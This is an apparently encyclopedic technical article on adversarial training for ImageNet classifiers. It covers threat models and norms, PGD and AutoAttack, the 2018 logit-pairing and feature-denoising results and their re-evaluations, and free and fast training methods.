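# Adversarial training on ImageNet and its focus on the l-infinity norm

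## Adversarial training, norms and the size of an ImageNet image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Changes to an image can fool an accurate network even when they are too faint for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that correctly classified 95.2% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attack that changed no pixel value by more than 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, cut its accuracy to 3.5%. Adversarial training is the defence that has best survived later attempts to break it. At every step of training, a program attacks the network in its current state, and the network then learns the correct labels of the altered images. A network of the same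 design trained this way had 45.8% accuracy under the attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87.3%.

ImageNet-1k, usually called ImageNet, is a much larger benchmark for image classifiers than CIFAR-10. It has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Most networks take in each ImageNet image at 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training takes more compute on a larger dataset, and the size of each image affects how strict a given limit on the attacker is in practice.

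### The training objective

Adversarial training requires a threat model, which is a precise statement of what the attacker may do. Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and allow any change whose norm is at most a radius ε. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm is the sum of all absolute changes. The RobustBench leaderboard uses the l-infinity norm with a radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. This lets the attacker shift each of the image's 150,528 values independently by up to four brightness levels.

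Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change, θ the weights of the network and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it, which is a much stronger property than resistance to a particular attack.

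To adjust the weights, the trainer needs the gradient of the inner maximum. Under Danskin's theorem, the trainer can get this gradient by finding the worst altered image, holding it fixed and taking the ordinary gradient there. The theorem does not strictly apply, because neural networks have kinks where the loss is not differentiable and no practical attack finds the true maximum. The case for the method is empirical, since the loss on attacked images fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained with it. The quality of the attack still limits how well the method works.

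Testing a network only against a weak attack can badly overstate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes one step. The network scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% under a multi-step attack of the same radius. It had overfitted to the narrow range of altered images that the single step produces.

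### Projected gradient descent and its step in each norm

The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. For one image it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed radius.
2. Send the image forward through the network to obtain the loss, and backward to obtain the gradient g of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
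3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss.
4. If the accumulated change now exceeds the radius, project it back to the nearest allowed change, and keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second point until K steps are done.

The norm enters at the third and fourth points. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the general rule for the step. Among all moves v of norm at most α, take the one that best lines up with the gradient:

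$$v_p = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le \alpha} v^\top g$$

Under l-infinity, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the best step changes every value by the full α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. Projection then clips each accumulated change to the range from −ε to ε. Under l2, the limit applies to the length of the whole change, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length α. Projection shrinks any accumulated change longer than ε to length ε without altering its direction.

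For l1, the rule puts the entire step on the single pixel value with the largest gradient entry, so the attack changes only one of 150,528 values at a time and progresses very slowly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore spread the step over the few largest entries. Their attack keeps the entries above a chosen percentile, takes their signs, and scales the result so that its l1 norm equals the step size. The number of entries to keep is hard to choose, and the limits of the pixel range make it harder. A pixel value already at 1 cannot go higher, so the attacked image must lie in the intersection of the l1 ball with the box of valid images. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that earlier l1 attacks had neglected this intersection and that published l1 robustness was therefore too high. They derived a better sparsity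 for the step and an exact projection onto the intersection.

### What the attack adds to the training bill

Ordinary training sends each image through the network once forward and once backward, then updates the weights. Adversarial training with K attack steps needs K of these forward-backward passes to build the altered image and one more for the update, or about K+1 passes per image.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, lists the training compute of several robust ImageNet models. One of them, Swin-B, is a vision transformer with 88 million parameters. It was trained on 384 million samples, equal to 300 rounds through ImageNet, with three attack steps per sample. Each sample therefore needed four forward passes, three for the attack and one for the weight update. A forward pass of Swin-B takes about 15.5 GFLOPs (billion floating-point operations), so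 the forward passes add up to 2.4 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. This matches the listed figure, which therefore counts only forward passes. A backward pass takes at least as much computation as a forward pass, and about twice as much when it includes gradients for the weights, so the actual total was between two and three times the listed one. The run was equivalent to about 1,200 rounds of ordinary training through the dataset.

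Wang and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps in the same paper, which provides a second check on the rule. One, two and three steps required relative compute of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, exactly the 2 : 3 : 4 ratio the rule predicts. One row of their model list fits less well. It gives two attack steps for a ViT-B/16, another transformer, but its compute figure of 2.7 × 10¹⁰ matches three steps at roughly 17.5 GFLOPs per forward pass. The rule also slightly overestimates compute when the software skips the weight gradients during the attack, which needs only the gradient at the pixels.

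The choice of norm affects K. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) used 5 attack steps for l-infinity on ImageNet but 15 for l1, because the search for a good l1 change takes longer to converge. By the K+1 rule, that is 6 passes per image for l-infinity and 16 for l1. This gives l-infinity a practical advantage on ImageNet, where a single pass already takes a lot of compute.

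Adversarial training also benefits from larger models, which take more computation to train. Mądry and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 architectures trained against PGD. The smaller one lost 13 points of accuracy on unaltered images, while a variant with layers ten times as wide lost 8. They argue that the network needs a more complicated decision boundary because it must separate whole regions around the images instead of single points. When trained against a strong attack, very small networks learned to give the same answer for every image.

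### The geometry of 150,528 dimensions

All changes of norm at most ε form a ball around the image. The l-infinity ball is a cube, the l2 ball is round, and the l1 ball has spikes along the single-pixel directions. Balls of equal radius look similar in two or three dimensions but differ greatly in the many dimensions of an ImageNet image.

At a corner of the l-infinity ball of radius 4/255, each of the image's 150,528 values has changed by the full 4/255. A single sign step of that size from the original image ends at such a corner, unless it would push some values outside the valid pixel range. The change has an l2 norm of 4/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 6.1, and an l1 norm of 4/255 times 150,528, or about 2,360. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tests its models at radii of 2 for l2 and 75 for l1, so the corner is about three times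 as far out as the l2 test allows and more than thirty times as far out as the l1 test allows.

Training against l-infinity attacks does not cover the l2 and l1 threat models, because those balls extend far beyond the l-infinity cube in some directions. An l2 budget of 2, spread evenly, moves each value by only 1.3/255, so the largest l-infinity ball inside the l2 ball has about a third of the standard radius. But the same budget concentrated on four values can move each of them across its full range.

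| Threat model | Radius | Change per value if spread evenly over the image | Values that can cross the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4/255 | 4/255 | 0 |
| l2 | 2 | 1.3/255 | 4 |
| l1 | 75 | 0.13/255 | 75 |

None of the three balls contains another. Adversarial training with the l-infinity norm changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, while an l1 attacker can change 75 pixel values by up to 64 times as much.

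To first order, a small change to the image raises the loss by roughly the dot product of the gradient and the change. The best l-infinity attack therefore raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the best l2 attack by ε times the length of the gradient, and the best l1 attack by ε times the largest absolute entry. If the gradient has size 1 at every pixel value, the l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks at the radii in the table raise the loss by about 2,360, 776 and 75. If it has size 1 at only 75 values and is zero elsewhere, the increases are about 1.2, 17 and 75, provided the pixel range leaves room for the l1 change. Training against l-infinity attacks reduces the sum of the absolute gradient entries, but that sum can be small while the few entries that an l1 attack uses remain large.

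Tramèr and Boneh proved that this tension exists in an artificial task with two classes. Each input has one strong feature that agrees with the label most of the time, and d weak features that are informative together but individually carry only a signal of order 1/√d under heavy noise. A classifier that reads the strong feature withstands small l-infinity changes, but an l1 attacker can flip it by concentrating the whole change on that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands small l1 changes, but an l-infinity attacker can reverse the sum by shifting all of them slightly. Tramèr and Boneh show that, for suitable radii, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They warn that the task is far simpler than real data. When they trained networks against several kinds of change at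 once on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, the conflict was milder, usually lowering accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each kind alone.

On ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained only against l-infinity attacks. It classified 29.8% of test images correctly under l-infinity attack, 17.7% under l2 attack at radius 2, and 0.0% under l1 attack, though the l1 radius was 255, well above the 75 in the table. A small vision transformer with the same kind of training scored 35.6%, 40.1% and 3.1%. So the geometry allows l-infinity training to fail against l2 attacks but doesn't make failure inevitable, and the outcome depends partly on the architecture. For linear classifiers, robustness to both l-infinity and l1 attacks guarantees some robustness to l2 attacks, but no comparable guarantee protects a network with only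 l-infinity training against l1 attacks.

### AutoAttack and the trouble with weak attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful change exists within the allowed radius or the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

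Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two ways in which PGD fails. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck at a mediocre loss. Its usual loss function, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks to zero when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant makes any network look that confident without changing its decisions, so a defence can make the attack fail without being more robust.

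AutoAttack, the test they built in response, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- The first is an automatic version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps. It begins with a step of twice the radius, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The second uses the same procedure with a loss that divides differences between class scores by other such differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
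- FAB, the third, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and observes only the network's output scores.

An image that is still classified correctly after all four attacks has undergone at least 1,900 gradient steps, compared with two or three per image in a typical ImageNet adversarial training run.

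Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 31.4% to zero. Another defence had a robust accuracy of 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% under all four attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%. These results suggest that their conjecture was nearly right for networks with plain PGD training but wrong for many later defences.

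The ImageNet models in the comparison fell in between. A ResNet with l-infinity training had a reported robust accuracy of 33.4% at radius 4/255, but the comparison measured 27.6%. For its l2 counterpart at radius 3, the reported figure was 35.1% and the measured one 28.3%. The measurements used 1,000 images, so their sampling error is about 1.4 points, too small to explain the gaps. On the l-infinity model, the targeted version of PGD alone lowered accuracy to 27.7%.

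Weak attacks are especially likely to mislead researchers who test a network in a norm it was not trained for. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that training against l-infinity changes can distort the gradients that l1 and l2 attacks rely on. A network they trained against all three norms appeared robust to each, but gradient-free attacks then reduced its accuracy to 52%. No dependable l1 test existed for larger images until 2021, when Croce and Hein combined their new l1 attack with an adapted Square Attack into an l1 version of AutoAttack.

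## The first multi-step training runs on ImageNet, 2018

Researchers first tried adversarial training on ImageNet in 2016, using single-step attacks. Teams at Google and Facebook trained with multi-step attacks in 2018. Outside researchers soon tested a model released with the Google work and found that it had almost no robustness. The Facebook models kept much of their robustness under the attack that the Facebook team had chosen.

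### Training on one-step attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time. They replaced half of the images in every batch with attacked versions. The attack shifted an image's pixel values in one step, in the direction that raised the predicted probability of the least likely class. They drew a random radius of up to 16/255 for each image, because a network trained at one fixed radius resisted only attacks of that radius.

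The adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of test images correctly against the same one-step attack at 16/255, compared with 29.5% for a network with ordinary training. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Training on this attack also protected the network against the other one-step attacks tested.

The protection did not extend to multi-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the least-likely-class step 20 times, moving each pixel value by one brightness level per step, the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 16/255 dropped to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the network with ordinary training. Even at 4/255, it reached only 7.5%, compared with 5.5%. They then tried using multi-step attacks during training, but the network gained no robustness and lost accuracy on clean images. They suggested that the task might need much larger networks.

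They did see some indirect protection against a black-box attacker, who has no access to the network and must compute the attack on a substitute. At 16/255, multi-step images that fooled one Inception v3 fooled a second copy only 13% of the time, compared with 56% for the one-step FGSM attack. The Inception networks in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) were more robust to such transferred attacks, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition between defences. A white-box attacker, who knows the weights and can compute gradients, still reduced the accuracy of this kind of defence to 1.3%.

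Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network can score higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones if the test is badly chosen. When they trained and tested with FGSM, the network classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly at 16/255 but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they attacked towards the least likely class, with accuracy of 72.0% under attack and 77.3% without, and when they used multi-step attacks, whose changes are more varied. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM shows the same effect.

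### Adversarial logit pairing

By early 2018, PGD training had withstood serious attempts to break it on small images, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They kept the 2016 work's Inception v3 network and its training mix of half clean and half attacked images, but switched the attack to PGD.

They also added a term to the loss. A network's logits are its raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give an image and its attacked version the same label, but nothing in the loss marks the two as versions of one picture. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises any difference between their logits:

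$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here J is the usual loss on clean and attacked images, f gives the logits, x̃ is the attacked version of x, m is the number of pairs, and D is a distance (Kannan and colleagues used an l2 loss). The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes differences between the logits of the two images in a pair.

The run used 53 workers with one Nvidia P100 GPU each. Each training step combined gradients from 50 workers, with the other 3 as backups. Each worker handled 32 images, for a batch of 1,600. Kannan and colleagues had first let the workers update the weights independently, but some gradients then arrived after the weights they were computed from had changed, and training converged poorly. The synchronous version took about six days.

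They tested the result with eight white-box attacks at an l-infinity radius of 16/255, using at most 10 steps, and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them. Inception v3 scored 27.9% with ALP and 3.9% with the same mixed training but no pairing term. The 2016 network scored 1.5%, and a ResNet-101 with ALP scored 30.2%. Clean accuracy was about 72%. Later tests did not support two conclusions that one could draw from these numbers: that multi-step training alone barely helped on ImageNet, and that the pairing term accounted for nearly all of the robustness.

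### More attack steps

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) at MIT tested the ImageNet model released with the ALP code. They first ran the supplied evaluation program and raised the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100, which sharply reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the intended wrong class in 98.6% of cases.

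Their plots of the loss around individual images suggest why 10 steps had been too few. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinarily trained network's, so gradient steps made slow progress. The attack still succeeded when given more steps.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but replied privately that the results in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The released model also had a different training recipe. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, pointed out that it was trained to classify only clean images and that attacked images appeared only in the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues' paper mainly recommended the mixed recipe, which trains the model to classify both. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but only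 casts doubt on the 27.9%.

Mosbach and colleagues tested both recipes on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset. A Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released was 31.8% accurate under a 10-step attack, 10.0% under an attack with 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when that attack could restart from 100 random points. For the mixed recipe, Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks, which were 9.4% accurate without pairing and 13.5% with it under the same strongest attack. Networks trained only on attacked images reached 16.3% without pairing and 16.5% with it. Pairing may therefore add a little robustness, but far less than the original comparison had suggested.

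A year later, Xie and Yuille (2019) came closest to a direct check on full ImageNet. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, they retrained a ResNet-101 with the published ALP settings. It scored 38.1% under a 10-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. They then compared training recipes on a larger network, ResNet-152, always at 16/255. The table gives accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by the number of attack steps used in training.

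| Training images | 30 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 39.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Clean and attacked | 20.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Clean and attacked, with ALP | 23.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Clean and attacked, normalised separately | 38.3% | 32.8% | 31.2% |

PGD training on attacked images alone, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed, worked on ImageNet even with 5 attack steps. Adding clean images to the training reduced robustness. Xie and Yuille traced this loss to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so an average over both represents neither well. Using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image restored most of the lost robustness, as the last row shows. Normalising each image on its own also restored it, to 39.0%.

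Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixed batches for networks with batch normalisation, and the ALP run also used mixed training. The harm depends on the radius. Xie and Yuille found that a network trained on mixed batches at 8/255 could still withstand strong attacks. Even so, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) again uses separate layers for clean and attacked images during training.

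### Targeted and untargeted attacks

All of the ALP accuracies above come from targeted attacks. A targeted attack picks a particular wrong class t and lowers the loss for that class, while an untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class y and accepts any error:

$$\text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t) \qquad\quad \text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

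In the ImageNet tests of 2018, the target class t was usually drawn at random from the 1,000 classes. For a photograph of a terrier, t might be "teapot", so the attack would have to make the network predict a very different class. An untargeted attack on the same photograph would succeed if the network predicted another breed of terrier.

Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks for this reason. They followed the advice of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who had argued that confusing two similar dog breeds is not a meaningful failure. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this advice suits papers presenting an attack, because forcing a chosen class is harder than causing any error. They argued that a defence should be tested against untargeted attacks, since resisting only random targets is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting every error. The objection has force, because a user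 who needs the right answer is not helped when the attacker causes a different error from the one intended. Engstrom and colleagues added that using targeted attacks also weakens training, since the attack no longer approximates the inner maximum of the training objective. Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that training with untargeted attacks gives more robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the released ALP model's accuracy at 0.6% under attacks with random targets and 0.1% under untargeted attacks. The gap was small because the model had so little robustness, but it can be very large for a robust network. The 2018 results also use a radius of 16/255, four times the later standard for ImageNet. Because the larger radius lowers accuracy while random targets raise it, there is no simple way to convert a 2018 figure into a modern one.

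### Feature denoising

The second multi-step project of 2018 came from Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) starts from an observation about feature maps, the grids of values that a convolutional network computes at each layer. Strong values tend to cluster on the object in a clean image, but after an attack they also appear all over the background, even though the pixels have changed only faintly.

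Xie and colleagues therefore inserted blocks that smooth the feature maps. In the best version, the block replaces the value at each location with a weighted average over all locations, giving more weight to similar ones. A small convolution then processes the result, and the block adds the output to its input, because smoothing alone would remove useful signal along with the noise. Training failed when they left out this addition. Their main model was a ResNet-152 with four such blocks.

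They trained only on attacked images, at a radius of 16/255, with 30 attack steps towards a random class. Training ran for 110 epochs on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 images each, for a batch of 4,096. Each image needed 31 forward-backward passes per epoch, so the run was equivalent to about 3,400 epochs of ordinary training, nearly three times as many as the later Swin-B run. The baseline networks, without denoising blocks, took about 38 hours to train for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152.

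Under a 10-step targeted attack, the denoising network scored 55.7%, twice the figure for ALP. Xie and colleagues then increased the attack to as many as 2,000 steps, and accuracy levelled off at 42.6%. The baseline ResNet-152 scored 52.5% and 39.2% in the same tests, so the denoising blocks added a little over 3 points and the rest came from adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell much more than in the 2016 work. The denoising network classified 65.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.1% for the same design with ordinary training.

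A version of the model also won the defence track of a 2018 competition, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. An image counted as correct only if the network correctly classified all 48 attacked versions of it. The perturbation radius was 32/255, twice the one used in training, but the attackers had no access to the network, so the score is weak evidence of white-box robustness.

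In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues at DeepMind applied an untargeted attack to the published networks. On the first 1,000 test images, the denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy at 16/255.

| Network, at radius 16/255 | Random target | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| ALP, released model | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-152, trained on attacked images | 39.2% | 6.3% |
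| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 42.6% | 7.5% |

Qin and colleagues suspected that a radius of 16/255 is too large, because they could see parts of objects from other classes laid over the original images, so the change was no longer imperceptible. They trained both designs again at 4/255, with 30 attack steps. Under an untargeted attack, the plain ResNet-152 scored 39.7% and the denoising version 38.9%. With 1,000 images, this difference is within the sampling error. The gain from denoising may therefore be specific to the large radius or the targeted test, whereas multi-step training clearly helped at both radii.

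### The cost of training and of checking

The ALP run used about 7,600 GPU-hours, counting the three backup workers. The ResNet-152 baseline for feature denoising used about 6,700, which would have taken nine months on a single V100. Training on this scale took place at Google and Facebook, or with their hardware. The feature denoising paper's first author did the work as an intern at Facebook. Qin and colleagues trained their comparison networks on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, and each adversarial run took 36 hours. The university group behind the Tiny ImageNet tests trained its own networks only on small datasets. Training methods that needed less compute appeared in 2019.

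Attacking a finished network takes far less computation than training it. Training the ResNet-152 baseline took about 4.4 billion forward-backward passes, while a 1,000-step attack on 1,000 images takes one million, or about an hour and a half on one GPU at the speed of the training run. Running 2,000 steps on all 50,000 validation images would take about 2% of the passes used in training. Some tests still take a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues did not run their strongest attack on ImageNet, which tries each of the 1,000 classes in turn, because it could take several days on 50 GPUs.

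Others can check a result with little compute only if the trained weights are public. Kannan and colleagues released code and some models, but not the ones behind their main result. Xie and Yuille used 48 GPUs for the closest replication but could not reconstruct the original set of eight attacks from its description. In *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*, Facebook AI announced the release of its training system and robust models, so Qin and colleagues could attack the published networks directly instead of training substitutes at 16/255.

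## Free and fast adversarial training

The adversarial training runs of 2018 each used 53 to 128 GPUs, which few organisations could afford. A group led by researchers at the University of Maryland set out to reduce this cost. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimated that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one, depending on the number of attack steps. This range fits the K+1 rule for attacks of 2 to about 30 steps, with the feature denoising recipe at the upper end.

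Measured slowdowns can be smaller than the rule predicts. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues found that training with 7 attack steps took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with a predicted 8 times. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained a ResNet-50 on the same dataset in 1.1 hours without attacks and 6.8 hours with 10 attack steps, which is about 6 times as long, compared with a predicted 11 times.

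Gupta and colleagues also found that attacks in the early epochs contribute little. A fully trained robust network classified attacked images generated early in its own training almost as well as clean ones. So they trained on clean images first and switched to attacked images later, which cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. The switch had to come before the learning rate dropped, because a network that had converged on clean images adapted poorly.

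### Free training

In PGD training, each backward pass supplies a gradient either for the pixel values or for the weights. But a backward pass runs through the whole network from the loss to the input, so it can supply both at little extra cost. Free training uses both gradients every time:

1. Take a batch of images x and add the change δ left over from the previous batch (zero for the first batch).
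2. Send x + δ forward and backward through the network once, to obtain the gradients with respect to the weights and the pixel values.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Move every value of δ by the full radius ε according to the sign of the second gradient, and clip the result to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat from the second point until the batch has had m passes, then move to the next batch.

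These replays would make an epoch m times as long, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. The total number of passes is then the same as in ordinary training, which is why the method is called "free". But each image comes up on fewer separate occasions, and the network may forget earlier batches while it trains repeatedly on the current one. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replaying clean batches in ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and small values of m had little effect on accuracy. The attack is also slightly out of date, because the weights change after each pixel gradient is computed and before the next pass.

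"Adversarial Training for Free!" reports ImageNet results for ResNet-50 networks trained against untargeted attacks at a radius of 2/255. Each run took less than 50 hours on one workstation with four Nvidia P100 GPUs, or under 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,700 for the larger ResNet-152 baseline of 2018. The method replayed each minibatch four times (m = 4), so 23 rounds through the dataset gave 92 forward-backward passes per image, compared with about 3,400 in the feature denoising run.

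| Replays per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| m = 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| m = 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

For m = 4, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The released ALP model had lost nearly all its accuracy in a similar test, so the small drop is good evidence that the robustness was real, although AutoAttack did not yet exist to test it further.

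The choice of m matters, and Gupta and colleagues object that finding a good value may take several runs, which reduces the time saved. The objection has some weight on ImageNet, where trying all four values in the table takes close to 200 hours, while a single run with a conventional two-step PGD attack took Shafahi and colleagues 174 hours. Later users can start from m = 4, but a new architecture or radius may need another search.

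### Fast training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training produced robust networks when FGSM training did not, even though both take full-size sign steps. One difference is that FGSM starts from the clean image, while free training starts from the perturbation computed for the previous batch. Because the previous batch contained different images, that perturbation is unlikely to be a good attack on the new ones. Wong and colleagues suspected that any non-zero starting perturbation would work.

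They tested this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. With a zero start, the FGSM-trained network had 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. It had 42.4% when training started from the previous batch's change, and 44.0% when it started from random noise. Fast training uses the random version:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

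The step size α is 1.25ε. With a single attack step, an epoch costs about twice as much as in ordinary training.

The step size α determines how varied the training images are. From a zero start with α = ε, every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ±ε. From a random start with α = 1.25ε, about 62% of the changes reach the limit of ±ε after clipping, and the rest are spread between 0.25ε and ε in size, if the gradient's signs are independent of the noise. With α = 2ε, even a value that starts at the opposite limit reaches the limit, so the variety disappears again. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 46.1% with a step of 1.25ε and 0.0% with a step of 2ε.

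For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues added techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks quickly. They raised the learning rate from zero to a maximum and then lowered it, which reduces the number of epochs needed. They also used mixed precision, in which the GPU does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, and increased the image size during training, using six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, six at 352 pixels and three on entire images. Wang and colleagues later used a related two-stage schedule for AdvXL, their training method for very large datasets.

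An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase, 53 in the second and 96 in the third. Fifteen epochs at the speed of the last phase would have taken 24 hours, so the smaller images halved the training time. Mixed precision saved another 17%. The runs trained a ResNet-50 on a single machine with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti consumer cards. For comparison, Wong and colleagues ran free training on their own hardware and tested all models with 50-step PGD and 10 random restarts.

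| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Robust accuracy was nearly equal, but clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower with fast training at the smaller radius and 5 points lower at the larger one. Part of the difference in training hours comes from mixed precision, which only the fast runs used. With mixed precision, free training took 38.8 hours, about 3.2 times as long as fast training. Most of the remaining gap comes from fast training's shorter schedule, since its 15 epochs need 30 passes per image and the free runs needed 92.

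Wong and colleagues tried the same schedule with free training in only one form, and it did not help. With the same compute as fast training, free training reached 27.8% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Wong and colleagues had not tuned the schedule for free training, and they warn against concluding that the two are incompatible.

Fast training uses a weak attack, so Wong and colleagues checked whether it only hides harmful changes from PGD. They used small networks trained on MNIST, for which a solver can decide exactly whether any harmful change exists. At a radius of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the fast network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. This check takes too much computation for ImageNet networks.

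### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.0% results above are examples of catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, a network first becomes robust to multi-step attacks as well, then suddenly loses that robustness while still resisting the one-step attack. The failure doesn't show in the training loss. Wong and colleagues found that starting the perturbation at zero, taking too large a step, and using some learning rate schedules or numbers of epochs could all cause it.

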